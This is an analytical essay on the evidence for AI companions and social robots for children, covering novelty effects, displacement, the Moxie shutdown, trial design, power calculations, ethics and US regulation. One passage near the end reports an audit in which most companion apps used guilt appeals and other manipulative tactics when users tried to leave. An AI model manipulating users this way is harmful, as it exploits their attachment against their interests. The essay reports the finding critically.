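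At the second survey, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using the chatbots. Many of the remaining 331 had not tired of them, and the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves.

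People who were using the chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for displacement, but the effect they estimate is very small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because they saw people less.

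The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers accounted for people's well-being at the start, but they asked about time spent with others only in the second survey. Suppose a woman moves to a new city, then sees fewer friends, feels worse and talks to Character.AI more. Her answers would fit displacement, even though the move came first and the chatbot may have helped.

People who stopped using a companion because they had made friends could create the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues counted everyone who had stopped as having zero use, so these people would strengthen the link between using a companion and seeing less of others. But the researchers found similar results when they left out everyone who had stopped, so this can't be the whole explanation.

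Dropout is a more serious problem, since nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey. Most had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Happier people and heavier users were both less likely to return. Happy heavy users would therefore be especially scarce among those who remained, which would make heavy use seem to go with unhappiness even if neither causes the other. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured in the first survey, which should remove much of this distortion, but they could not adjust for what happened to people later in the year.

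Zhang and colleagues cite another longitudinal study, by Folk and Dunn, among work that links companions with greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less contact with other people. This observational evidence is a reason to test in a trial whether companions displace contact with other people, but it is not yet good evidence that they do.

### What carries over to children

The finding most likely to apply to children is that first impressions poorly predict later ones. In several of these studies, adults changed their ratings within a month, and in the older robot studies, children's interest changed over similar periods. The direction of the change is harder to predict. Adults came to like the colder AI more, and a child might also come to prefer a plain, dependable toy to an effusive one.

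The size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to children. British adults found a warmer AI much more engaging at first, but the nine- and ten-year-olds in Chicago did not enjoy a robot that claimed to have feelings any more than one that denied having them. If children don't share the adults' initial preference for warmth, a warmer AI may have a smaller early advantage to lose. The Chicago trial was small, though, and its robot was teaching a lesson rather than acting as a companion.

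The lack of lasting benefit in adults is only weak evidence that children would not benefit. Most adults in these studies already knew how to hold a conversation, and many lived with a partner. Ten minutes of practice a day might do more for a shy eight-year-old who is still learning. A child might also be easier to harm, for instance if they talked to an AI instead of learning to cope with other children, who interrupt and disagree.

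Displacement would also work differently for children. School puts most of them among their peers for several hours a day, so an AI companion would mainly displace time with others after school and at weekends. Parents can also limit a young child's use, which nobody does for an adult. Neither protection helps much if a teenager talks to an AI in bed or through lunch break.

Children may also differ in what they believe about the AI. After a month with a warmer version, the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial were 11 points out of 100 more inclined to say that AI seems conscious, and 5 points more inclined to say that it is conscious. One conversation did not significantly change their beliefs about whether it is conscious. Young children may start out less certain that a talking toy has no feelings, and none of these studies can show whether months of conversation would reduce their uncertainty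 or add to it.

The first-semester students who texted each other were probably the closest in age to teenagers, and they were surrounded by other newcomers who wanted friends. A lonely twelve-year-old may have nobody to text, so the more relevant comparison for that child is between the students who used the chatbot and those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot group did no better than the journal group.

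## Where does the comparison with classroom technology fail?

The case for distrusting short studies of AI companions borrows its reasoning from classroom technology. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A new product holds children's attention because it is new.
2. That attention produces the benefit.
3. The newness wears off.
4. So the benefit shrinks, and a short study overstates it.

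The novelty argument applies fairly well to a mathematics program. A pupil who finds the program exciting does more exercises and learns more, then does fewer once the excitement fades. An AI companion differs from a mathematics program in several ways, some of which make short studies overstate the benefits even more than the argument suggests, while others make them understate the benefits.

### Can a chatbot stay new?

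Children grew bored with scripted robots partly because the robots repeated themselves. A language model can generate new conversation each day, for example about the latest football match. If repetition was the problem, a modern companion might hold a child's interest for much longer than the older robot studies suggest.

The four-week British trial of warmer and colder AIs is the best test of this idea, and its results are discouraging. The AI could say something different every day, yet people still found the warmer versions less engaging as the month went on. Memory didn't help either, although people noticed it. Kirk and colleagues report that participants rated the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 when it could draw on earlier chats and 33 when it couldn't. Warmth may partly substitute for memory, since the warmer versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the colder ones among people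 whose AI remembered nothing.

People may have tired of the AI's manner rather than its subject matter, as they might tire of a friend who is delighted by everything. The trial used short conversations with a model far smaller than the leading ones. A current model that could recall a year of a child's life might do better.

Fading excitement is also weaker evidence of failure in a companion than in a mathematics game. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships, while attachment deepens and the relationship continues to benefit people. In their trial, however, people's sense that the AI understood them declined along with their enjoyment, and only their sadness at parting grew, which doesn't look much like a deepening friendship.

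Families can stay attached to a robot for years after a child stops learning from it. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, returned to families who had hosted a reading robot for several months in 2021, when their children were aged 3 to 6. Four years later the children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 of the 19 families interviewed still had the robot. Some kept it charged or played music on it. A record of reading sessions would have missed this affection, although the affection doesn't mean that the robot is still helping the child.

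### Nobody has to talk to a companion

Classroom software may keep some of its benefit after the novelty wears off because a teacher can make bored pupils finish the exercises, whereas a child who is bored with a companion can stop using it.

Suppose a companion makes children 0.3 SD less lonely for as long as they use it, and does nothing for those who have stopped. If 90% of the children given one are using it in week 2 but only 20% in month 6, the average benefit across all of them falls from 0.27 to 0.06 SD. A short study would greatly overstate the later average, even though the companion still worked just as well for the children who kept using it.

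Children don't always stop that quickly. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had already used a talking robot at home for up to three months. Of 19 children who kept it for another eight weeks, 16 used it daily or nearly every day, according to their parents or guardians. That figure may be somewhat high, because the robot kept no record of use and the researchers had asked these families to carry on as usual.

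With young children, a parent can also act as the teacher would and start the sessions. In the eight-day trial of the storytelling robot *ELLA*, some children started most sessions themselves, while parents usually started them for others. Companies that test a companion in families with keen parents may therefore see steadier use than they would in ordinary families.

Freedom to choose can also lead to much heavier use. A mathematics lesson ends at a set time, but a companion may be available at any hour. Longreads (2026), introducing a magazine feature on robots for autistic children, describes such a robot as "a patient companion, available 24/7". A trial in which children use a companion for ten minutes a day can't show what happens to a child who talks to one for three hours every night.

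### When engagement and benefit come apart

In a classroom, attention matters because it helps pupils learn, but a child's relationship with a companion may itself be the intended outcome. If so, the novelty argument may apply more directly to companions than to classroom technology, because a child who enjoys the companion less is already benefiting less. A pupil who gets bored with a mathematics program still keeps some of what they learned while they were enthusiastic.

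Supporters also hope that companions will improve children's relationships with other people, but engagement may not help with that. Meng and colleagues tested this by taking the robot away. Like the two-week Chicago trial, theirs was a randomized trial of a companion-like robot with children, but it lasted eight weeks.

The robot, Qrobot, is a small desktop penguin that responds to speech, tells stories and runs quizzes, some about naming emotions. It is closer to a talking assistant than to Replika. The researchers randomly assigned 20 children to keep it and 20 to have it put out of sight and reach, then assessed them after four and eight weeks. The table shows how much the gap between the two groups' scores had grown since the start.

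| Outcome | Gap after 4 weeks | Gap after 8 weeks | Group that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by guardians | 2.6 points | 6.5 points | Kept the robot |
| Social motivation, rated by guardians | 5.8 points | 13.4 points | Lost the robot |
| Empathy, rated by guardians | 3.9 points | 8.5 points | Lost the robot |
| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes, tested | 1.8 points | 3.9 points | Lost the robot |

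A four-week study would have found less than half of the eventual reduction in anxiety and of the apparent social harm. All four gaps were already statistically significant by then, so it would have found the right direction for each, but an even shorter study might not have. One mother said that her child began to seek more interaction with the family "from the third week on", bringing a picture book and asking her to read.

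The robot seems to have calmed the children who kept it. Anxiety stayed almost level among the children who lost it, so their loss doesn't explain the gap between the groups. The children were also enthusiastic about the robot, since those who kept it gave it an average of 98 out of 100 for ease of use. One boy who kept it could answer its questions about emotions but often seemed confused or indifferent when his sister cried.

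The social results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Social motivation in the group without the robot rose by 8.4 points, or about 1.4 SD, which is an extraordinarily large improvement to get from putting a robot penguin away. Guardians supplied three of the four ratings and knew which group their child was in, so their expectations could have biased the results. That would explain the pattern only if they expected a robot to make children both calmer and less sociable, but many parents might expect that.

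Families also replaced the robot with other activities. Of 18 guardians in the group without the robot, 11 described more shared activities such as reading or outdoor play, and nine described more television or tablet use. The children may have gained from extra time with their parents, which would be an effect of removing the robot but not evidence that the robot had harmed them. Meng and colleagues did not measure how children divided their time, and they treat displacement as a hypothesis. The trial also can't show how these children would have fared if they had never had a robot.

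### Benefits that take time to appear

A mathematics program can start teaching on the first day, but the Australian survey's findings on ChatGPT suggest that a child may need to trust a companion before it can help. A study that ends before a child tells the companion about being bullied will miss any benefit of talking about it.

Kirk and colleagues found that this kind of openness can grow over a month. After the first week, adults assigned to personal conversations were 4 points more comfortable, on a 100-point scale, sharing personal information with the AI than those assigned to debate policy. By the fourth week the difference was 9 points. The gap in how much they relied on the AI, for instance by acting on its advice, rose from 7 points to 10. But the personal-conversation group ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, so trust grew without producing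 the benefit that supporters hope for. That benefit may take longer than a month to appear, or trusting the AI may not help.

Short studies can also underrate a plain companion, since the adults in that trial took time to warm to the colder AI. According to Kirk and colleagues, AI companies make a similar mistake when they train models on people's preferences in single conversations. A child may then receive a companion tuned to make a good first impression, which would make the first session an especially poor guide to later ones.

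Skills also take practice. A shy child might need several weeks of rehearsal before trying a conversation at school, and several more before the attempts go well. Students using a programming game showed a dip and then a partial recovery, and a companion study could end during a similar dip. Hwang and colleagues studied adults for four weeks because earlier research suggested that such patterns take at least that long to emerge. Four weeks may be enough to see a trend change, but a child who is only then starting to use a new skill would need longer.

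### Comfort that only has to last for a hospital stay

Some benefits don't need to last. *Social Robots for Hospitalized Children* (Logan, 2019) reports a trial with 54 hospital patients aged 3 to 10. Each child had one 30-minute session with a robotic teddy bear called Huggable, a tablet showing an animated version of the bear, or an ordinary plush bear that a staff member held and moved.

The robot Huggable chatted, told jokes, sang nursery rhymes and played I Spy. Hospital specialists supplied its voice and other operators moved its limbs and eyes from outside the room, so it wasn't an AI. The trial tested whether a robot's body could comfort a sick child when a skilled adult did the talking.

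Children reported feeling happier with Huggable than with the plush bear. Boston Children's Hospital's *'Huggable,' a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress* reports that 93% of the children who met the robot called it fun and 92% wanted to play with it again, compared with 75% and 63% for the plush bear. The tablet did about as well as the robot. Wristbands that recorded physical signs of stress showed no significant differences between the groups.

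The researchers left out five of the 18 children assigned to Huggable, because of technical faults, problems with the wristbands or fear of the robot. If all five had been counted and none had enjoyed it, around 70% of the children would have called it fun, a slightly smaller share than for the plush bear. That is the worst case, since a child who pulled off a wristband may still have liked the robot. But a hospital would want to know how many children the robot frightens.

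The novelty of a talking bear may explain much of Huggable's appeal, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to cheer up a frightened six-year-old for half an hour. Hospitals also keep admitting new patients, so the bear will be new to many of the children who meet it. A school that buys software for the same pupils to use all year doesn't have this advantage.

The length of a hospital study can overstate how long each child spent with a robot. *Impact of a Social Robot on Hospitalized Children* describes two soft companion robots that stayed in the playroom of a Japanese children's ward from May 2024 to March 2025. The ward had the robots for about ten months, but most patients were probably there for only days. A few days is a suitable length if the robots are meant to ease a short stay. *Can social robots improve the hospital experience of children?* suggests judging such robots by anxiety,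 distress and cooperation during care, which staff can observe on the day.

The exception is a child with a long illness who meets the same robot repeatedly. Kevin Hommel, a psychologist in Cincinnati, asked in MIT News' *Study: Social robots can benefit hospitalized children* whether children would stay interested or the robots would "lose their luster". The Huggable team hoped to develop a version that children could take home. A claim about that version would need evidence from months of use rather than from an enjoyable half hour in hospital.

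### Slow harms and growing children

Classroom software mostly replaces other teaching. If pupils learn less because a computer has replaced a good teacher, a trial that compares them with an ordinary class will include that loss from the first week. An AI companion may instead replace time with family and friends, and the harm from missed conversations may not appear for months.

In the home study *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities*, children often gave the robot more elaborate answers than they gave their parents. That looks like a success over one week, but over a year, a child who has already told the robot about school might have less to say at dinner. The researchers raise this as a risk but did not observe it. Rosalsky (2026), in *The Trojan Teddy Bear*, reports a similar concern from a child-development expert, who sees real promise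 in AI toys but fears that they could crowd out human relationships.

A slow harm of this kind could reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose a companion improves a child's well-being by a steady 3 points, but lost time with friends lowers it by another 0.2 points each week. The child would be 2.2 points better off at week 4, no better off at week 15, and 2.2 points worse off at week 26. Novelty doesn't cause this decline, because the 3-point benefit never fades.

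Children also change during a long study. Zhao and McEwen describe research by Kühne and colleagues in which eight- and nine-year-olds saw a robot as most humanlike at their first meeting and generally less so later, though some kept seeing it as humanlike. If a child is comforted by believing that a toy cares, the comfort may fade with the belief, and so might any distress at leaving the toy alone.

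A comparison group of the same age would show how much children's loneliness changes simply because they are growing up, but not whether a companion that helps at five will help at seven. Schools give pupils harder material as they get older. It is less obvious how a companion should change as a child grows, particularly one designed to appeal strongly to five-year-olds.

### When the companion disappears

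Pupils rarely mourn the software their schools lose when a company fails, but the end of Moxie, a talking robot designed to build children's social skills, was different. Moxie cost $799 and was for children aged 5 to 10, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). In early December 2024 its maker, Embodied, told customers that it was closing because an investor had pulled out. A social media post of 3 December, quoted by AppleInsider, described a father who had to break the news to his daughter and said "to a kid this feels like a death of a family member".

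Embodied told families in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would probably stop working "within days", that it could do nothing without the company's servers, and that the company could not offer refunds. The terms of service allowed the company to end the service at any time without notice. Embodied included a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

The robots lasted longer than that. In *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, a thread on a robot owners' forum, Chris gave 17 January 2025 as the release date for OpenMoxie, software that would let families run the robot without Embodied's servers. In *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied said it would shut the servers down by 30 January and could not help anyone install the software. One family on the forum had moved house and missed the deadline. *Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) examined the company's messages and users' reactions,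 and concluded that the emotional and technical burdens had fallen on parents.

If a year-long trial of Moxie had begun in September 2024, with questionnaires due in December, March and September, many of the children would have been preparing to say goodbye to the robot in December. By March, most of them might have had no working robot. The researchers could still have measured how the children fared after the shutdown, but they could not have separated the effect of losing Moxie's help from the upset of losing Moxie. A four-week trial in the spring of 2024 would have ended before the shutdown, but its results would not have warned parents that the robot might stop working.

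Nobody knows how badly the shutdown affected most children. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes videos of children crying as their parents explained what was happening. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, searched social media for such videos and found 11 directly about the shutdown. They chose four that showed distress, played them to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. The study is useful on public opinion, but it can't show how common distress was, because parents don't usually film a child who isn't upset.

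In the trial with autistic children, by contrast, guardians reported no lasting distress after the robot was gone. One child asked for it a few times and adapted after about a week. But the researchers had briefed those families in advance, and the families could have the robot back when the trial ended, an assurance that Moxie's owners did not have.

A companion can also change without disappearing. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that users may experience a large enough update as the loss of the companion they knew. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analyzed online communities of companion users, found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure.

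Updates cause problems for researchers even if no child minds them. The Moxie that Embodied tested in 2019 predated current chatbots, while the one it switched off used a large language model. The evidence about the early version was already weak, and by 2024 the product had changed. The early results could therefore overstate or understate how much the newer Moxie benefited children.

### Which way the errors run

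The argument from classroom technology best supports the prediction that early enthusiasm for a companion will fade. Its weakest assumption is that enthusiasm produces the benefit, because a child can be fond of a companion that does little good, or benefit from one that has become an unexciting habit. The table shows how each difference would affect a study lasting a few weeks.

| How companions differ | Likely error in a short study |
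|---|---|
| Children can stop using them | Overstates the average benefit, if it ends before many have stopped |
| They can vary what they say | Overstates it by less than the scripted-robot studies suggest, if variety holds children's interest |
| Attachment can grow as enjoyment falls | Understates the risk of dependence |
| Trust and social skills build slowly | Understates the benefit |
| Comfort may be needed only briefly | None, if the claim covers only that period |
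| Lost time with people does its harm slowly | Overstates the overall benefit, and may report a benefit where there is a harm |
| Children's understanding changes with age | Could go either way |
| The product can change or close | Misses the distress of a closure; an update could push the error either way |

These errors run in different directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. A four-week study could underestimate how much a companion calms a child and also miss most of its effect on the child's friendships.

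## What would a study need before it could claim lasting benefit?

To support a claim of lasting benefit, a trial would have to follow children through most of a school year, take the companion away, and measure the children again months later. Nobody seems to have done this. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched a collection of more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Much of that research covered short-term outcomes, and little of it examined pupils' emotional and social development. By November, Stanford SCALE's update (2026) had raised the count to 52.

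A trial might test whether a tablet-based companion makes children aged 8 to 11 less lonely. The researchers would recruit children who already score as fairly lonely, because children who are not lonely have little room to improve. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge*, a meta-analysis of 16 randomized trials, found larger effects among people who were lonelier at the start. If the trial found a benefit, the maker could claim it only for lonely children.

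### Eight months with the companion, six months without

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| September | Two rounds of questionnaires, then random assignment |
| Weeks 1–4 | Children get used to the tablet |
| Weeks 5–34 | Ordinary use at home, through to mid-May |
| Week 32 | Main measurement of benefit during use |
| Week 34 | All the tablets go back |
| Following four weeks | Checks for distress, and reports from teachers and classmates |
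| November | Main measurement of benefit after use |

The study would treat its first four weeks as a familiarization period. Researchers would collect data during those weeks but base no claims on it, because children would be excited by the tablet and still learning how it works. Researchers would have to randomize the children before this period. If every child tried the companion for a month and researchers then randomized only those who still liked it, the trial would exclude the children most likely to quit.

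During the first 16 weeks, children answer three short questions about loneliness. Tests in weeks 4 and 12 alone would have missed the dip in the middle of the Brazilian programming course. Weekly questions would show a dip like that but might annoy the children. Half of each group could instead answer in odd weeks and half in even weeks, which would give a weekly average while each child answers fortnightly. After week 16, monthly questions should be enough.

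A school year gives friendships time to form or lapse, and includes holidays, when use often falls. Each child returns the companion in mid-May, before term ends, so that teachers and classmates can see how the child gets on without it. Researchers take the main measurement two weeks before the return, and before reminding anyone of the date, because children in one Japanese classroom became keener on a robot once they heard it was leaving.

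By November, any sadness about losing the companion should have faded. Most of the children will also have a new teacher, who never saw the tablet and has no stake in whether it worked.

### Three comparison groups

The researchers divide the children into four equal groups. One group gets the companion, and each of the others gets a different comparison condition. All four groups answer the same questions on the same days.

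| Comparison group | What the children get | What it rules out if the companion group does better |
|---|---|---|
| Usual life | Questionnaires only | Growing up, the time of year, and the effect of regular questions about feelings |
| New activity | A drawing and animation app on the same tablet, with new material as often as the companion | The excitement of a new gadget, and the extra attention that comes with it |
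| Plain AI | The same AI, voice and memory, without claimed feelings or shows of personal interest | The benefit of having any AI to talk to |

The drawing app is a fair comparison only if it is about as attractive as the companion. Guingrich and Graziano set a useful precedent by comparing Replika with word games. Researchers should also ask families at the start how much they expect their product to help. If parents expect more from the companion than from the drawing app, an expectancy effect could still explain the result.

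Including the plain AI tests whether the companion's claimed feelings, the most contentious part of the product, are needed. If the plain AI and the companion both reduce children's loneliness more than the drawing app does, and by the same amount, then conversation helps and the claimed feelings are unnecessary. A developer could then remove them, along with any risk of dependence they carry. The plain AI has to be polite and good at conversation, though, or children will do better with the companion only because the plain AI is unpleasant.

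### Who reports the results

Loneliness is a private feeling, so the main outcome has to be the child's own answers to a questionnaire. But a child who is fond of the companion may give answers that make it look good, so the trial also needs reports from people who don't work for the maker and don't know which product the child has. Teachers can rate how the child gets on with others, classmates can name the children they play with, and a trained observer can watch the playground. Parents see more of the child than anyone, but they can't provide these reports because they know which product the child has.

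A study would need to measure time with other children separately, because a companion could make a child feel better while replacing friends. Each month, the family could record whom the child spent time with after school on one randomly chosen weekday and during the day on one randomly chosen weekend day. If the companion group reports less loneliness but spends less time with other children, the maker should have to report both results together.

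Usage logs should go straight to the researchers and record when each conversation began, how long it lasted and who started it. The reading-robot study showed that logs can be misleading without interviews, so researchers should also ask children who stop using the companion why they stopped. Guingrich and Graziano asked adults the same question in their follow-up survey.

When the children return the tablets, they and their parents rate the children's distress that evening, a week later and a month later. Many children would be upset to lose any tablet, so the researchers compare the companion group with the drawing-app group to measure how much more upset the companion group is, and for how long.

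Before recruiting anyone, the researchers would need to publish their analysis plan in a public registry. The plan should specify the main outcome, the two dates on which it will be judged, an intention-to-treat analysis, and how they will handle missing answers. Without such a plan, they could measure many things and report whichever came out well. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, warns against this with an invented example in its *Health Products Compliance Guidance*. A company tests a brain-stimulation device on eight measures of depression and finds an improvement on one. Even if the device did nothing, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference would be about one in three, assuming the measures were independent.

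Three comparison groups create the same problem on a smaller scale. The plan can solve it by fixing the order of the comparisons: usual life first, then the drawing app, then the plain AI. The researchers stop claiming benefits at the first comparison that doesn't show one. This keeps the risk of a false positive at 5% across all three comparisons for each outcome and date.

### How many children?

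By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. That 80% is the trial's power. For two equal groups, the number of children needed in each is about

15.7 / d²

where *d* is the true effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 is the cutoff for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of children.

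| True effect (SD) | Needed per group at the end | Recruited per group if 30% are lost | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 90 | 360 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 249 | 996 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 560 | 2,240 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,243 | 8,972 |

Suppose a four-week pilot finds an effect of 0.5 SD, and the researchers plan a year-long trial with 63 children finishing in each group. If novelty inflated the pilot's result and the true effect at week 32 is 0.2 SD, the trial has only about a 20% chance of detecting it. Many readers would wrongly take a nonsignificant result to mean that the companion doesn't work. With groups this small, a difference has to reach about 0.35 SD to be significant, so any significant benefit the trial found would overstate the true effect by at least three-quarters. Another team might then use that inflated figure to plan its own trial.

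Published averages are not much safer for choosing a sample size. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* reports an average effect of 0.65 SD at the end of programmes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.26, and no significant effect at follow-up. A study would need 10 people per group to detect an effect at the top of that interval and 6,280 per group to detect one at the bottom.

Loneliness trials have mostly been small. *Are loneliness interventions effective in reducing loneliness?* (Lasgaard, Løvschall and colleagues, 2022) covers 54 randomized trials with 6,379 participants in total, an average of about 118 each. A trial of that size, split into two groups, has roughly enough participants to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. *Loneliness as an active ingredient in preventing or alleviating youth anxiety* includes trials with as few as 57 and 77 participants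 that did not report having enough statistical power.

It is better to plan the trial around the smallest effect that would matter to a family. To detect an effect of 0.2 SD, the trial would need 560 children per group if 30% drop out. Dropout may be higher than that. Zhang and colleagues got only 37% of their adult Character.AI users back after about a year, and at that rate each group would need about 1,060 children. A larger trial wouldn't remove the bias that dropout can cause, so money is better spent on keeping in touch with families than on recruiting more children.

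Disuse increases the number of children a trial needs even more than dropout does. If the companion helps its users by 0.2 SD but half the children stop using it and get no benefit, the average effect falls to 0.1 SD and the trial needs four times as many children. Researchers can offset some of this increase by adjusting for each child's loneliness at the start. If starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment cuts the number needed by about a third.

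Even 2,240 children might be too few to show whether the companion's claims to have feelings help. In the British trial, the extra benefit of a warmer AI for adults' social health was probably no more than 0.10 SD, and a trial of 2,240 children would usually miss an effect that small. But if the companion and plain AI groups had the same average results, the researchers could rule out an extra benefit of more than about 0.14 SD. If there were money for only two groups, it would be best to keep the companion and the drawing app, because comparing them tests for novelty most directly.

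### Is it fair to the children?

A parent has to consent, and the child should also agree, which researchers call assent. An eight-year-old can understand that the companion is a computer program, that it has to be returned in May, and that nobody will be cross if he or she wants to stop. Researchers should ask again every month or so, since a child who agreed in September may want to stop by February. Families also need to know who can read the conversations and when an adult will step in, for example if a child mentions being hurt at home.

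The case for running the trial is that many children already confide in AI while nobody measures what happens to them, and researchers would at least monitor the children in a trial. The objection is that it would also give companions to children who might never have used one, and lonely children may be the most likely to become dependent. Researchers could partly address this by recruiting families who already plan to buy a companion and randomizing whether they get it now or after the study. The results would then apply to families who already wanted a companion, and they may use it more than others would.

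A very unhappy child in any group should get help from a counsellor, even though this will shrink the differences between groups. Researchers should offer the companion to families on the waiting list afterwards only if it turns out to be safe.

An independent committee should review the results as they come in, using stopping rules agreed in advance. It might end the trial if the companion group became 0.2 SD lonelier than the usual-life group, or pause it if the AI gave a dangerous reply to a child in distress. More than two hours of use a day for a week might trigger a call to the child's parents. The committee should not stop the trial early because the companion seems to be working. Medical trials sometimes do this so that everyone can have the better treatment, but a novelty effect would also produce good results at week 8.

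A study can also increase exposure in stages. Forty children might use the companion for two weeks with a parent in the room, then 200 for two months, and only then the full groups. The early stages would catch common problems but not rare ones. If the companion seriously upset one child in 200, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no such case among the first 40 children, and a 94% chance of seeing at least one among 560.

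The version tested should also let children leave easily. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, when a user said goodbye. A researcher could not ethically expose a child to these tactics, and if a company removed them for the trial but restored them for sale, it would be selling an untested version.

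The companion group in such a study may soon be illegal in New York. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars operators from giving users they know to be under 18 an AI that suggests it has human emotions, implies a personal relationship, or asks unprompted questions about the child's feelings. It also bars the AI from using personal matters that the child shared in an earlier session. The law has no explicit exemption for trials, so researchers there could probably test only the plain version, which would also be subject to the limit on using earlier sessions.

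### What if the product changes before the trial ends?

Developers object that by the time a trial lasting more than a year ends, the product it tested will no longer exist. The objection is fair, because evidence about last year's version may be of little use in judging the one a pupil uses now. EdSurge's *EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (2026) describes a review of ten companies that sell teaching materials, only one of which had third-party evidence that its AI features improved learning. Some tools at one Pennsylvania school had built-in AI that staff hadn't been told about.

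One reply is to test a design feature instead of a brand. Researchers could, for example, keep one version of the AI fixed for the whole trial and vary only whether it claims to have feelings. The findings should still apply after the model is replaced, though not indefinitely, since claimed feelings might affect children differently when they come from a much more convincing AI.

Developers can then re-test after each major update. They could give the new version first to a random group of existing users and compare the two versions for a month. Families shouldn't know which version they have, because a "new" label alone can raise ratings. A month is enough to find out whether an update makes children more upset or doubles their use. The month's results can predict the effect on loneliness a year later only if the long trial has already shown that early changes of this kind are associated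 with later changes in loneliness.

Companies can also keep monitoring after release by sending short questionnaires to a random sample of families and having an outside body review the results. Without a comparison group, a rise in loneliness might reflect the time of year. But monitoring covers far more children than any trial, so it has a better chance of finding rare harms.

None of these replies makes a four-week study evidence about effects over a year. If a product does change too fast for anyone to test its lasting effects, its maker has no basis for advertising them.

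### What schools and advertisers have to show

American education law has four tiers of evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023), strong evidence requires a well-designed experiment with a statistically significant benefit, and moderate evidence requires a well-designed study with a closely matched comparison group. Promising evidence can come from a correlation if researchers adjust for differences between the groups. The lowest tier requires only a research-based reason to expect a benefit and continuing efforts to study the effects.

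For its competitive grants, the department also wants evidence for the top two tiers to come from at least 350 people at more than one site, and it checks the study's quality, including attrition. But no tier has a minimum trial length or requires a follow-up, so a well-run two-week trial of a companion in two school districts could count as strong evidence. The department rejects products with overriding harmful effects, but only on outcomes that somebody measured, so a companion can't fail for reducing time with friends if its developer never asked about it.

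Schools often don't need even this much evidence. According to the California Department of Education, certain federal school-improvement funds require evidence from one of the top three tiers, while other programmes under the same part of the law can rely on the lowest. There may also be fewer checks on the evidence in future. Chalkbeat's *U.S. Department of Education releases vision for reshaping federal research* (2026) reports that an adviser recommended limiting the What Works Clearinghouse to practice guides and similar tools, after cuts eliminated more than 100 jobs at its parent institute, IES. But the administration had not committed to the change, and IES's *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026) reports 271 new study reviews in about four months.

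Recent child-safety laws mostly concern harm. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that California now requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. A companion could meet all of these requirements without benefiting children.

The FTC's advice on advertising comes closer to what parents need. The agency expects companies to support most claims of a health benefit with randomized trials that have a proper comparison group and an intention-to-treat analysis. If an advertisement states or implies that a benefit will last, the trial and any appropriate follow-up should be long enough to show it. Customer testimonials and satisfaction surveys don't count as support, and a company can't make up for weak evidence by using words such as "promising" or "helps".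 In another of the FTC's invented examples, two six-week trials find that a supplement slightly reduces body fat, but an equally good 12-week trial finds no effect. The FTC would consider the advertiser's claim that the supplement substantially reduces body fat unsupported.

The FTC expects advertisers to have adequate support for any objective claim before they publish it. "Reduces loneliness" would probably count as an objective claim, though "your child's new best friend" might count as mere enthusiasm. A maker might argue that easing loneliness isn't a health claim, which could lower the standard of proof.

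The FTC's guidance does not have the force of law, so it is uncertain how firmly the agency could enforce it. In 2026 a federal judge dismissed a company's challenge to the FTC's standard as premature, leaving open whether the agency has the authority to demand such evidence (Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026, *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*). The law firm Keller and Heckman argues in *FTC's Clinical Trial Requirement Threatens Food Claim Rules* that the FTC has gone too far, because courts have traditionally asked what experts in the field would require for a particular claim. In 2015, for example, a court accepted a probiotic maker's evidence although the FTC's expert wanted a stricter trial. The firm noted in June 2026 that the FTC had not yet based any enforcement action on the guidance, although the advertising industry's appeals board had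 adopted it the month before.
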